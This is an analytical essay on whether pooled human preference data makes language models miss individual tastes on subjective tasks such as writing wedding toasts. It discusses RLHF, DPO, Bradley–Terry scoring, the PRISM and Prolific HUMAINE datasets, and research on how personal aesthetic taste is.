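# Why language models miss subgroup and individual preferences on subjective tasks, and what individual-level human data could add

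## The argument for individual-level data and the ideas behind it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in two broad stages. They first learn patterns from an enormous body of text. Developers then train them further on people's judgements of their answers, so that they give more of the kinds of answers people like. Developers usually pool the judgements of many people, so the model is trained on which answer won but not on who chose it. Some researchers think this is a mistake wherever tastes differ. They argue that models will serve particular audiences and individuals well only if developers collect much more data on who judged what and how each person used the model.

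A best man asks a chatbot for a three-minute wedding toast about his brother and gets several drafts. One opens with the night the groom locked himself out of his flat in a towel, another is short and sincere, and a third builds up to a line about the late grandmother who introduced the couple. The groom's mother, his old flatmates and the bride will rank these drafts differently, and none of them is mistaken. If the best man instead asks how many days there are between the proposal on 14 February and the wedding on 5 September, the correct answer in a non-leap year is 203, whatever anyone prefers.

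Writing the toast is a subjective task, one on which informed people can prefer different answers without any of them being mistaken. A preference is a recorded choice or rating by a particular person on a particular occasion. A taste is a lasting disposition to judge some works or answers better than others. If the mother picks the towel story once, that preference might reflect her taste, the order in which she read the drafts, or the wine she was drinking. Much of the dispute over individual-level data is about how to distinguish taste from these other influences on a preference.

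### How preferences train a model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual procedure. Developers start from a model that already follows instructions, draw two answers to the same prompt from it, and ask a person which is better. They do this many thousands of times. To turn the choices into something a computer can optimise, they assume that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

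P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. With equal scores, the chance is 50%. A one-point lead raises it to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%.

Developers cannot observe r, so they train a second network, the reward model, to estimate it. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. This loss is large for a pair when the reward model scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers while penalising it for moving too far from its starting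 point. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model without a separate reward model. It adjusts the model's weights so that each chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that the language model's probabilities can then replace the reward model's score.

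The function r depends on the prompt and the answer but has no term for the person, which matters when tastes differ. DPO, whose objective *TLRS-DPO* (2026) calls the foundation of modern preference alignment, has the same gap in its standard form. If the mother picks the grandmother draft and a flatmate picks the towel, both votes affect the same score, and training can at best find a value that fits the mixture.

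Reward models also have a more basic problem with judging writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team and the research group M-A-P, tested them on 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese, after removing pairs in which errors or a large difference in length might determine the preference. Four conventional reward models matched the human verdict 52.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Such models reach 95% on an established test of objective tasks.

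The conventional reward models missed a quality that trained readers largely agree about, so that result doesn't prove that models need data on individual taste. The human verdicts came from annotators who had each done eight hours of training on a common scoring guide, and a pair entered the test only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the winner. Pairs like the mother's and the flatmate's would tend to drop out. A newer kind of reward model, which writes out its reasoning before it judges, reached up to 81.8% on the English pairs, recovering much of the lost accuracy without any information about individuals.

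### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

Pluralistic alignment means building models that serve or represent people whose values and preferences differ. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that RLHF fits models to an "average" preference, treating human variation as noise. They define three alternatives, which require quite different data.

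An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of views that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The best man would get the comic draft, the sincere one and the one with the grandmother, and choose among them. This approach suits advice, where a single confident answer can sway people more than it should. But someone has to decide which answers to include, and too wide a range gives fringe views false balance.

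A *steerable* model can answer a question in a way that faithfully reflects a given attribute, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value. "Write it for a room full of Methodists" is a steering request. Sorensen and colleagues warn that if the attribute is broad, the model may flatten the people who share it into a stereotype.

A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If three in ten British adults would write a comic toast, the model would write one three times in ten. This is useful for testing a survey on simulated respondents, but not much use to a best man who needs one toast and doesn't want it chosen at random. Someone also has to decide which population the model should copy, and for most open-ended requests nobody has measured how often people would give each answer.

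A developer can map the range of answers, or estimate how common each is, with one judgement from each of many people. Steering a model towards a group requires judgements labelled by group. The developer needs several judgements from the same person only when steering towards an individual, such as the bride, rather than a group, such as "women of thirty". The case for individual-level data is therefore a case for steerability towards individuals, which most people call personalisation.

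### What individual-level data looks like

Individual-level data consists of judgements or conversations linked to the person who produced them, with several per person. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe a large public example in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Everyone first completed a survey on characteristics such as age, religion, education and country, and described in their own words how an AI system should behave and what they valued in life. Then 1,396 of them talked with 21 different language models, producing 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers, or about 49 answers for each person who took part in this stage.

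Participants began each conversation with a prompt they wrote themselves, sometimes on any topic they liked and sometimes on their values or an issue that divides their community. Up to four models replied. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. The conversation continued with the top-rated model, which gave two new replies to rate at every turn. Afterwards, participants rated their reasons for choosing that model and wrote comments. A pseudonymous identifier links each score to the participant's profile, so a researcher can check whether someone who marked down a hedged answer about abortion also marked down one about divorce, which is impossible with pooled votes. Participants were paid £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so they earned about £10.50 each on average.

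Kirk and colleagues used the data for three case studies. The first looked at what people talk about. Age, gender, ethnicity and region had some influence on topics, but people of different backgrounds often asked nearly the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants all asked some version of whether God exists. People still rated the answers differently when the question was held fixed.

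The second case study ranked the models. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States, and Mistral's 7B model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this movement is probably due to chance, since random samples of 100 people were enough to reshuffle the top ten.

In the third, Kirk and colleagues simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people from representative samples, picked each group's favourite model by average rating, and looked at how the wider population had rated it. Smaller groups more often chose a model that suited the population badly. All-male groups tended to choose models that served everyone else worse. Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to choose models with a higher average rating across the population than representative groups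 of the same size did, but those choices left non-white participants worse off.

The most popular model in the US sample won only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. The warning is fair, but the 45% figure is weaker evidence of differing tastes than it seems. People with identical tastes would also split their votes if they used the rating slider inconsistently and the four models were similar in quality. Votes could also split because participants wrote different prompts, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

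PRISM has other limits here. Its participants all used English, and they skew white, Western and educated. The researchers told the models to stay within 50 words, which is too short for most wedding toasts, and steered the conversations towards values and controversies, so the dataset is better evidence about opinions than about taste in prose.

### The argument, premise by premise

With these pieces in place, the argument for individual-level data runs as follows.

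1. On subjective tasks, people differ from one another in stable ways.
2. Pooled training loses those differences.
3. Group labels, such as country, age or religion, do not recover them.
4. Individual-level data does recover them.
5. So models that are to serve distinct audiences and individuals need more individual-level data.

The most important word in the first premise is "stable". In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 regular users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote. They then compared each user's ranking with the overall ranking, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.43 with Elo, the chess rating system, and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry. They call this strong evidence that public rankings fail most users.

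These differences don't yet show that people's tastes differ. The threshold for inclusion was 25 votes, and someone who cast 25 votes across 20 models would have seen each model only two or three times. Rankings based on so few votes would vary even if all 115 people had exactly the same taste. Two methods also gave very different results on the same votes, which suggests the rankings are unreliable. The differences may well be real, but showing that they reflect taste requires evidence that each person's choices are consistent with one another.

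The second premise follows almost directly from the formula, since r has no term for the person. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) says that traditional systems treat preference data as homogeneous, and that conflicts between preferences make them unstable to learn. Even without knowing who expressed each preference, though, a model can learn from pooled data to use clues about the person in the prompt. A request for "something filthy for the lads", for example, reveals a good deal about the person making it.

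The third premise is a matter of degree, because labels carry some information and the question is how much they leave out. The bride and her sister, for example, may share a country, a generation and a church and still disagree about the towel.

The fourth premise is the hardest to support, because individual-level data has to improve on cheaper options. One is pooled training on a varied crowd. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 PRISM participants returned to try models adapted to them, and the gains over pooled training were only marginal. Another option is to ask people what they want, since the best man can type "funny, no dead relatives" in seconds. Even if all four premises are granted, the conclusion holds only if people cannot or will not spell out what they like and the records developers already hold are too thin.

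### A recent statement of the case

Gârbacea (2026) defends most of this argument in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a position paper (an article that argues for a stance and need not report an experiment). Gârbacea argues that pooled training aims at an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, training on the average favours directness and produces a model that suits the 40% badly. Someone in the minority on formality, length and tone gets a model that is wrong for them on all three.

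The example is sound, but it assumes that the model cannot tell the two camps apart from what they write. Gârbacea also claims that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's long section on risks.

Gârbacea answers six objections and partly concedes several. Gârbacea grants that a model with a detailed profile of someone's values and weak spots could manipulate them, and that a system that satisfies people's current tastes too well might stop those tastes from developing. Gârbacea calls the worry about cost valid but overstated, and admits that new users remain a problem because a system has no data about them. Preferences do shift with mood and framing, Gârbacea concedes, but some, such as communication style, stay fairly steady. To the objection that personalization would undermine shared standards,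 Gârbacea responds with "bounded personalization". Under this approach, style, tone, length and format may vary by user, which would easily cover a wedding toast. Value-laden topics need safeguards, and factual accuracy and safety stay the same for everyone.

Gârbacea's reply to the "good enough" objection is less convincing. The objection is that most users seem content with current models, so there is little reason to improve them. Gârbacea responds that these users have never tried anything better and cannot know what they are missing. That may be right, but it is a prediction about how users would react to something better, and it needs to be tested in an experiment.

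Gârbacea, a leading advocate of personalisation, accepts something close to the four premises but does not accept that the remedy is a vast new effort to collect data. Gârbacea calls exhaustive annotation "unnecessary" because newer methods adapt to a person from a handful of examples.

### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

People who say that models need "more human data" can mean at least three things. Suppose a developer can afford 60,000 new ratings of wedding toasts. It could buy one rating each from 60,000 people in the labour pool it already uses, and would learn that pool's average taste more precisely. It could recruit raters from countries, age groups and faiths that its earlier data missed. This would change whose average the model learns and, if the ratings were labelled by group, would help the developer steer the model towards a particular group's preferences. Or it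 could ask 1,000 people for 60 ratings each, the only one of the three options that would let it check whether a person's second choice resembles their first.

Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another. In PRISM, the finding that groups of 100 chose better than groups of 10 supports collecting more data, and the finding about all-male groups supports collecting more varied data. Neither supports asking the same person 60 times. A large dataset can also contain little data about each person. In the Chatbot Arena data that Gârbacea and colleagues used, only 115 of the 13,383 people, fewer than 1%, had cast at least 25 votes.

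The four premises support only the third conclusion, more data per person. This could mean that a developer needs a long record of every user it wants to satisfy or, more modestly, that it needs long records from some people to train a model that can infer a new user's preferences from a few examples. Gârbacea's claim that a handful of examples is enough counts against the stronger reading but not the modest one, because a model still has to learn from some people's records how a person's choices relate to one another.

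## How far people differ on matters of taste, and how much of the difference is noise

The case for individual-level data assumes that people differ from one another in stable ways. The usual objection is that preference data is noisy, because people disagree with themselves as well as with each other. If a groom's mother ranks three wedding toasts one way in June and another way in July, her June ranking was not much of a guide to her taste. Disagreement between raters is consistent with both views, so the test is how much of it would remain if the same people judged the same things again.

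### Three parts of a rating

Suppose 200 wedding guests each score 40 toasts. Any one score is a sum:

score = overall average + shared taste + personal taste + occasion noise

Shared taste is how far the guests' average rating of a toast is above or below their average for all toasts. Personal taste is how much more or less one guest likes that toast than the others do, and would still do so next month. Occasion noise is any variation that would not recur, such as the effect of a bad mood, a slip of the finger or having just read a very poor toast.

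Statisticians measure the size of each part by its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If the parts are unrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the scores, so each part accounts for a percentage of the total. For example, shared taste might account for 20%, personal taste for 30% and noise for 50%.

Without information about who is scoring, a predictor can at best give each toast's average score across guests, which explains 20% of the variance. A predictor given every guest's lasting opinion of every toast explains 50%, and the other half can't be predicted from the guests' tastes. If the scores have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the mean) of 2 points, the first predictor's typical error is 1.8 points and the second's is 1.4.

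Personal taste makes up 30 of the 50 stable points, which is 60% of the stable half but only 30% of the total. For the same guests, an advocate of personalisation can therefore correctly say that taste is mostly personal, and a sceptic can correctly say that personal taste explains less than a third of a rating.

Developers mostly collect choices between two answers rather than scores. If all three parts follow bell curves, the best general predictor in this example would correctly predict which of two toasts a guest prefers 65% of the time, and the best personal predictor 75%. Two guests would agree on 56% of pairs. A guest who compared the same pair twice would make the same choice 67% of the time.

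Now suppose each guest scores each toast only once. Averaging over the guests still reveals the shared 20%. The remaining 80% is how guests differ from the average, and we can't tell from a single score whether a guest would differ in the same way again. Recruiting another thousand guests gives a more precise estimate of shared taste but doesn't separate personal taste from noise.

To separate personal taste from noise, the researcher has to ask the same guests to score the same toasts again. In this example, scores from two different guests correlate at 0.2, because shared taste is all they have in common. Two scores from one guest for the same toast correlate at 0.5, because they also reflect that guest's personal taste. Researchers call this second correlation test–retest reliability. The difference between the two correlations, 0.3, is due to personal taste.

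A looser test checks whether a guest who liked one rude joke also likes the next. It also takes several judgements from the same person, and it detects only the part of personal taste that carries over from one toast to another. But a developer wants that part most, because the next toast will be new.

Averaging repeated ratings also reduces noise. If a guest scores a toast on four separate occasions and the researcher averages the scores, the noise variance falls to a quarter and the stable share of the total variance rises from 50% to 80%. Noise is therefore a good reason to distrust a single rating, but it isn't evidence that people lack personal tastes.

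### Faces, paintings and films

In *Once More*, Hönekopp (2006) ran this kind of test on faces. Most researchers in the field had written that people largely agree about who is attractive, because average ratings hardly changed from one group of judges to the next. Hönekopp pointed out that averages become reliable with enough judges, even if individual judges agree very little. If 80 judges' ratings correlate with one another at only 0.10, their averages still reach a reliability of 0.90. The same pattern appears in *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, where average beauty ratings for a set of images correlated at 0.976 between random halves of the raters, while individual raters' scores correlated with one another at about 0.40.

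Hönekopp asked judges to rate photographs of faces from 1 to 7, then rate them again a week later in a new order. He did this three times with different faces and judges.

| Faces and judges | Correlation between two judges | Correlation between one judge's two ratings | Personal share of stable taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 white faces, 31 white judges | 0.39–0.40 | 0.74 | 49% |
| 60 Asian, Black and white faces, 31 judges from the same three groups | 0.31–0.34 | 0.72 | 56% |
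| 54 white faces, 100 students | 0.42–0.43 | 0.73 | 44% |

Personal taste was about as strong as shared taste in all three experiments. Unexplained error made up only about a fifth of the total variance, so these judges were much more consistent than the invented wedding guests. Some of that consistency may come from remembering their earlier answers, since they judged again after only a week.

The percentages in the table exclude the tendency of some judges to score everyone low. Counting that tendency as taste raises the personal share to between 57% and 65%. There is some reason to count it. Hönekopp found that judges who gave lower ratings also tended to spend less time looking at the faces, which suggests that they actually liked the faces less. For choices between two chatbot answers, the lower percentages in the table are the relevant ones, because a harsh judge is harsh on both answers.

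The result depends heavily on which faces the judges see. When Hönekopp reanalysed only the half of the faces with middling average ratings, the personal share rose to 84%. With only the top and bottom quarters, it fell to 35%. The amount of personal taste was nearly the same in both analyses, but the amount of shared taste was nearly ten times larger in the second because those faces differed so much in general appeal.

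Similarly, almost everyone should pick a good chatbot answer over a broken one, which would make their tastes look shared. Personal taste and noise should decide more of the choices when both answers are competent. An estimate of how much people's tastes differ therefore holds only for answers with about the same quality gap as those in the study.

How far people differ also depends on what they are judging. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of unfamiliar faces on gender correlated at 0.87 with their own earlier ratings and 0.79 with other people's. For dominance, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. By the same subtraction as before, about 9% of the stable variation is personal for gender and about 40% for dominance.

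Taste in art is more personal than taste in faces. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) applied Hönekopp's method to 95 women who rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 faces. The women's taste was 75% personal for the artworks and 40% personal for the faces.

Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) compared more kinds of image in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), participants rated how pleasing the images were and, in a separate task, pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourites on the screen. In both tasks, they agreed most about faces, then landscapes, and very little about architecture or art. Chamberlain (2022) puts agreement between observers at 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture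 and 8% for visual art in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*.

Vessel and colleagues found that people were about as consistent with themselves when rating art and buildings as when rating faces and landscapes, so the extra disagreement about art comes from personal taste, not careless rating. The institute's press release overstates this when it claims that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite. That describes opposite rankings, whereas agreement of 8% means that one person's ranking barely helps predict another's.

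An earlier experiment by Vessel and Rubin (2010), in *Beauty and the beholder*, suggests why. People agreed much more about pictures of real scenes than about new abstract images (46% versus 20% in Chamberlain's summary), though each person was self-consistent on both. Vessel and Rubin think this is because most people have similar associations with a beach or a car park, but not with a new abstract pattern.

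A wedding toast is also a cultural artefact, so taste in toasts may be closer to taste in paintings than to taste in faces. But a toast also has to serve a purpose for a particular audience, and most guests would agree that it had failed if the speaker forgot the bride's name. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* extends the pattern to sound, and *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* lists technical writing and peer reviews among the things studied this way. Most of the evidence is about pictures, which people can judge in a few seconds.

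Film ratings are noisy too, and *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) evaluated that noise. People may score the same film differently at different times, so even an algorithm with perfect knowledge of their tastes would make errors. Researchers call this limit on accuracy the "magic barrier". For the wedding guests, it is the typical error of 1.4 points. A person's ratings can still be useful, but a developer who doesn't know the limit can't tell whether a disappointing personalised model needs more data or is already as accurate as the noise allows.

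### Prolific's study of chatbots

Prolific, the company through which PRISM recruited its participants, runs a much larger evaluation of chatbots called HUMAINE. Each participant talks to two anonymous models about a subject they choose. They then compare them on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and ethics, and pick an overall winner. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models by 23,707 people in the UK and US, with data up to June 2026.

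Prolific first tried to predict the overall winner from the conversations. Its researchers trained predictors on features such as length, structure, hedging and flattery, along with quality scores from a language model. Accuracy stalled at about 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing how the predictor worked moved accuracy by at most half a percentage point. A version that used only numerical summaries of the text's meaning reached about 59%.

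They then tried three ways to get past 66% accuracy. First, they had a language model read both conversations and pick the winner, and also gave it the rater's own past reasoning, but accuracy changed by only about a point. Next, they sorted raters into hidden classes with different preferences, which didn't help. Finally, they had a language model explain choices it had seen, turned the explanations into features such as "cites named sources", and scored the conversations on these features without revealing which had won. This made predictions 1.4 points worse, so the explanations had been rationalisations.

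Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) found similar figures in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, using 10,794 creative and everyday comparisons from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Seven reward models matched the users' choices between 60% and 69% of the time on average. The best of them scored 84% on a general test of reward models.

Two-thirds is close to the 65% that the best general predictor would achieve in the wedding example. If 66% is the limit for a predictor that knows nothing about the rater, the same bell-curve arithmetic puts shared taste at about 23% of the variance. The other 77% could be anywhere from all noise to all personal taste. People who judged the same two conversations again would pick the same winner only about 57% of the time if it were all noise, and every time if it were all personal taste. Prolific acknowledges that the unexplained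 part could be either a signal it can't yet extract or inconsistency within people. It had not run the test–retest study that would show how much of it is noise, but it plans to.

Prolific argues that 66% accuracy is a natural ceiling, because the five ratings each person gives mostly move together and a single underlying factor explains 65% of their variance. The match between the two figures is probably a coincidence, though Prolific thinks it probably isn't. The 65% measures how closely a person's five ratings agree with each other, not how well a conversation predicts them. The two figures are also on different scales, since random guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A predictor that captured 65% of the variance would pick the winner about 80% of the time.

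Rater information did not improve predictions, but this is only weak evidence against the first premise because Prolific had little data on each rater. The 23,707 people cast 50,769 votes, about two each on average. Only 9,681 of them made two or more comparisons, and 2,386 made five or more. Their comparisons also involved different models and subjects.

The same design weakens Prolific's claim that people mostly agree on which answer is better once they pick a winner. Each participant judges their own conversations, so no two people judge the same pair. Prolific infers agreement from how predictable the votes are, and 66% is a modest basis for calling taste "broadly consensual".

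Prolific found more consistency in how people reach a verdict. In about 42% of votes, the rater favored the same model on nearly everything. In about 41%, some of the four dimensions decided the vote and the rest were ties. In the remaining 17%, the rater preferred one model overall but thought the other was better on at least one dimension. These three groups divide into around 15 finer patterns. A rater who had followed a pattern once was on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to follow it again, even with other models and subjects.

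The rarer patterns must account for much of that average, because 2.7 times 42% is more than 100%. A recurring pattern could also reflect how someone fills in forms. A rater in a hurry who clicks the same model five times will look decisive in every comparison. Habit probably isn't the whole explanation, since the patterns vary sensibly with the subject. In conversations about health, law and religion, raters more often preferred one model but trusted the other more. Raters were also slightly less willing to use the winner again when their answers conflicted (4.27 out of 5) than when all their answers favored the same model (4.52).

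A rater's history also helped predict whether they would choose a winner or call a tie. It raised the prediction score from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence of stable differences between people, but knowing how often someone calls a tie does little to help a developer write better responses for that person.

### What the "about 1%" measures

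Prolific's headline claim is that demographics "explain about 1% of how people judge". The result in the body of the report is narrower. Demographic group predicts about 1% of how engaged a rater is, measured by how much the rater writes in optional comments. Elsewhere in the report, Prolific gives a third description of the same 1%, as being about predicting how a person will vote.

Prolific reports a different statistic, Cramér's V, for the way people judge. It runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), and was about 0.05 between demographics and the three families of judgement. No group was over- or under-represented in any family by more than about a percentage point. The headline is broadly right because the association is very weak, but the precise number it gives doesn't measure that association.

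Weak effects on individuals can still shift averages. Models from DeepSeek and Qwen ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK, while Claude Opus and GPT chat models ranked three to four places higher in the UK. Many models in the middle of the ranking are nearly tied, so a slight difference in national preferences across thousands of votes is enough to reorder them.

### What the votes reward

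Prolific also estimated which qualities of an answer win votes. The table shows the odds ratio for a one-standard-deviation advantage in each quality, first across all votes and then adjusted for each model's general strength. A ratio above 1 means that the quality helps. The last column converts the adjusted ratio into the chance of winning an otherwise even contest.

| Quality | Odds ratio, all votes | Odds ratio, model strength held fixed | Chance of winning an even contest |
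|---|---|---|---|
| Substance (achieving the user's goal) | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

People reward flattery, though less than substance, and don't reward length. A reward model trained on the raw votes would learn an effect of flattery more than twice as large as the adjusted one. For the raw effect to be larger, the models that win more often would have to flatter more. Prolific's explanation, that weak models happen to be sycophantic, can't be right as it stands, because weak models lose more often and their flattery would make the raw effect smaller than the adjusted one.

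Voters chose a more effective answer that was neither longer nor more flattering about 2.5 times as often as they chose a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering. These two kinds of vote seem to make up only about a quarter of the total, judging by the shares Prolific gives for 2025 and 2026. The rest are mixed cases. But answers that engaged the user had an advantage even when substance was equal, and reasoning models ranked in the bottom half despite getting top marks for helpfulness and completeness.

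A language model scored the responses for substance and sycophancy, so these results depend on its judgement. When Prolific removed the effects of flattery, length and unfounded confidence from the ranking, the order of the models hardly changed, and the two versions had a correlation of 0.99. Flattery matters more for training than for ranking because training can make every model more flattering at once.

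The share of contests decided by surface qualities has risen from 6.6% in mid-2025 towards 9% in 2026. Prolific attributes this to the models becoming more alike in substance, so that small differences decide more of the votes. We would expect this from Hönekopp's results on faces of middling attractiveness.

Prolific sells access to human participants and their data, so its business benefits from a finding that demographics aren't enough and that people should be measured more thoroughly. It has also published several results that don't help its case, including that rater profiles failed to predict winners. Its commercial interest is a reason to check the headline claims in its reports against the full text.

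### When disagreement is signal

Some researchers object to treating all disagreement between annotators as noise. They use "human label variation", a term Barbara Plank introduced in 2022, for disagreement that reflects real ambiguity or differences in perspective. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank distinguish it from annotation error, which includes misread instructions and misplaced clicks. They argue that better guidelines and interfaces can reduce errors, but that developers shouldn't try to eliminate human label variation. They think datasets should preserve it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German), because it records the plurality of human values.

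Xu and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2025) on two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure annotation error accounted for less than 25% of those cases. This is a strong argument against discarding every disputed example or keeping only the majority vote. Xu and colleagues recommend releasing each annotator's judgements, which takes little extra work once they have been collected.

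Some disagreement comes from neither mistakes nor lasting differences in taste. A rater might honestly prefer a sincere toast on Tuesday and a funny one on Friday, without misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button. We couldn't tell much from either choice about what she would like on Sunday. Low error rates therefore don't show that disagreement is stable, and neither does a large number of raters. In the Infinity-Chat dataset, 25 people judged each answer. Their ratings can show how divided people are on one occasion, but not whether they would divide the same way again.

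Near-ties add to the noise. Two independent annotators checked 50 of the LMArena comparisons that Jia and colleagues used, and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them. Many users must have been choosing between two answers they would have been happy with. Jia and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to suggest reasons for preferring each answer, and found that the reasons for winning and losing answers did not form separate clusters. They conclude that people have no unified preferences on subjective questions. But the same result would appear if the same person wanted a long answer about Rome and a short one about dinner, or if users had picked between near-equals more or less at random.

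Goree's *When Algorithms Approach Subjective Problems, Who Are They Correct For?* describes a survey in which about 200 people each chose between two photographs 100 times, with a different pair each time. Labels made by averaging earlier ratings predicted some people's choices more than 55% of the time and others' less than 30%. Neither gender nor education explained whose choices the labels predicted poorly. Goree takes this as confirmation that there is no neutral perspective in matters of taste. That may well be true, but with 100 choices each, chance alone would produce a gap of about 27 points between the best- and worst-predicted of 200 people. Unless many people were near the extremes, chance would roughly account for the gap and also explain why gender and education didn't predict it.

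When people waver between answers, it does no harm to an estimate of how often a population would choose each one, but a developer who wants to serve individuals has to know who is wavering. Gârbacea's example, in which 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like caveats, could describe two groups that each deserve their own model. It could equally describe a single group in which everyone picks the direct answer 60% of the time. The pooled votes would be identical, but personalisation would help only in the first case.

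A developer can measure how often people agree with themselves by repeating a small share of its comparisons. If it asks 1,000 people for 60 judgements each and uses ten of the 60 to repeat earlier comparisons after a few weeks, it gets 10,000 repeated choices, enough to estimate the rate of agreement to within about one percentage point. PRISM-X compared people's stated preferences two years apart, which is useful but a less demanding test of consistency, since someone can keep saying that they like short, sincere toasts and still choose a different kind.

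## What is lost when preferences are pooled into one score

Even if repeated judgements showed that people's tastes in wedding toasts are stable, a developer might not need to know who cast each vote. A single score from pooled votes might still serve most people well, so the second premise depends on what that score leaves out.

### Two camps and one score

A chatbot asked for a wedding toast can write a comic draft (A) or a sincere one (B). Of the users who ask, 60% prefer A by 2 units and 40% prefer B by 4. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these units into how reliably someone chooses. A user who prefers A by 2 would pick it 88% of the time, and one who prefers B by 4 would pick B 98% of the time.

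The developer asks each user once and doesn't record who answered. A's share of the votes is:

0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−4) ≈ 0.536

The reward model has to fit a single gap, d, between the two scores. Its average loss over many votes is −0.536 log σ(d) − 0.464 log σ(−d), which is lowest when σ(d) equals 0.536. At that point d is ln(0.536 / 0.464), or about 0.14 in A's favour.

No user is as close to indifferent between the two drafts as this score suggests. The score also ranks the drafts in the wrong order if the developer wants the highest average utility, meaning how much people value an answer. A's average utility is 0.4 lower than B's, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4.

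The order flips because σ flattens out. B's supporters already vote for it 98% of the time, so a stronger preference can add almost no votes. If they preferred B by 10 units instead of 4, the average preference would favour B by 2.8, but the pooled score would still put A ahead by 0.11. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) derives a general version of this result. It assumes that a person's preference is a weighted sum of an answer's features and that the feature differences between answers follow a bell curve. Pooled training then recovers a weighted average of people's preferences that gives the least weight to the people who choose most consistently.

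Whether this is a loss depends on how much people care about the choices they make consistently. Someone might always pick British spelling over American but hardly care which is used. If the people who prefer draft B are like that, draft A may still be the better one to give everyone.

The pooled figure matches neither group's preferences, and it is further from the smaller group's. A's 54% vote share is 35 percentage points from the rate at which A's supporters would choose A, and 52 points from the rate at which B's supporters would. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024) proves that with two groups, the minority is always further from the pooled figure, and that the minority's distance from it grows as the majority gets larger.

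Training the language model then widens the gap. In the standard formula, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(d / penalty), where the penalty is the weight on staying close to the starting model. If the starting model writes both drafts equally often and the penalty is 0.1, a 54 to 46 vote for A leads the trained model to write A about 81% of the time.

### When there are more than two answers

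With three or more answers, a reward model that gives each answer one score can't always match every head-to-head vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the reward model ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. They assume unlimited votes, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

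In a version of the example that adds a rhyming draft, users always vote for the draft they prefer. The 60% rank the comic draft first, the sincere one second and the rhyming one last. The 40% rank the sincere draft first, the rhyming one second and the comic one last.

| Draft | Votes against comic | Votes against sincere | Votes against rhyming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comic | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
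| Sincere | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rhyming | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The sincere draft gets the highest score even though 60% of users prefer the comic one. That may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks the sincere draft last. But if the rhyming draft were removed from the comparison, the comic draft would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also exploit the rule. If the comic draft's supporters pretended to like the sincere draft least, the sincere draft's average would fall to 40% and the comic draft would come first.

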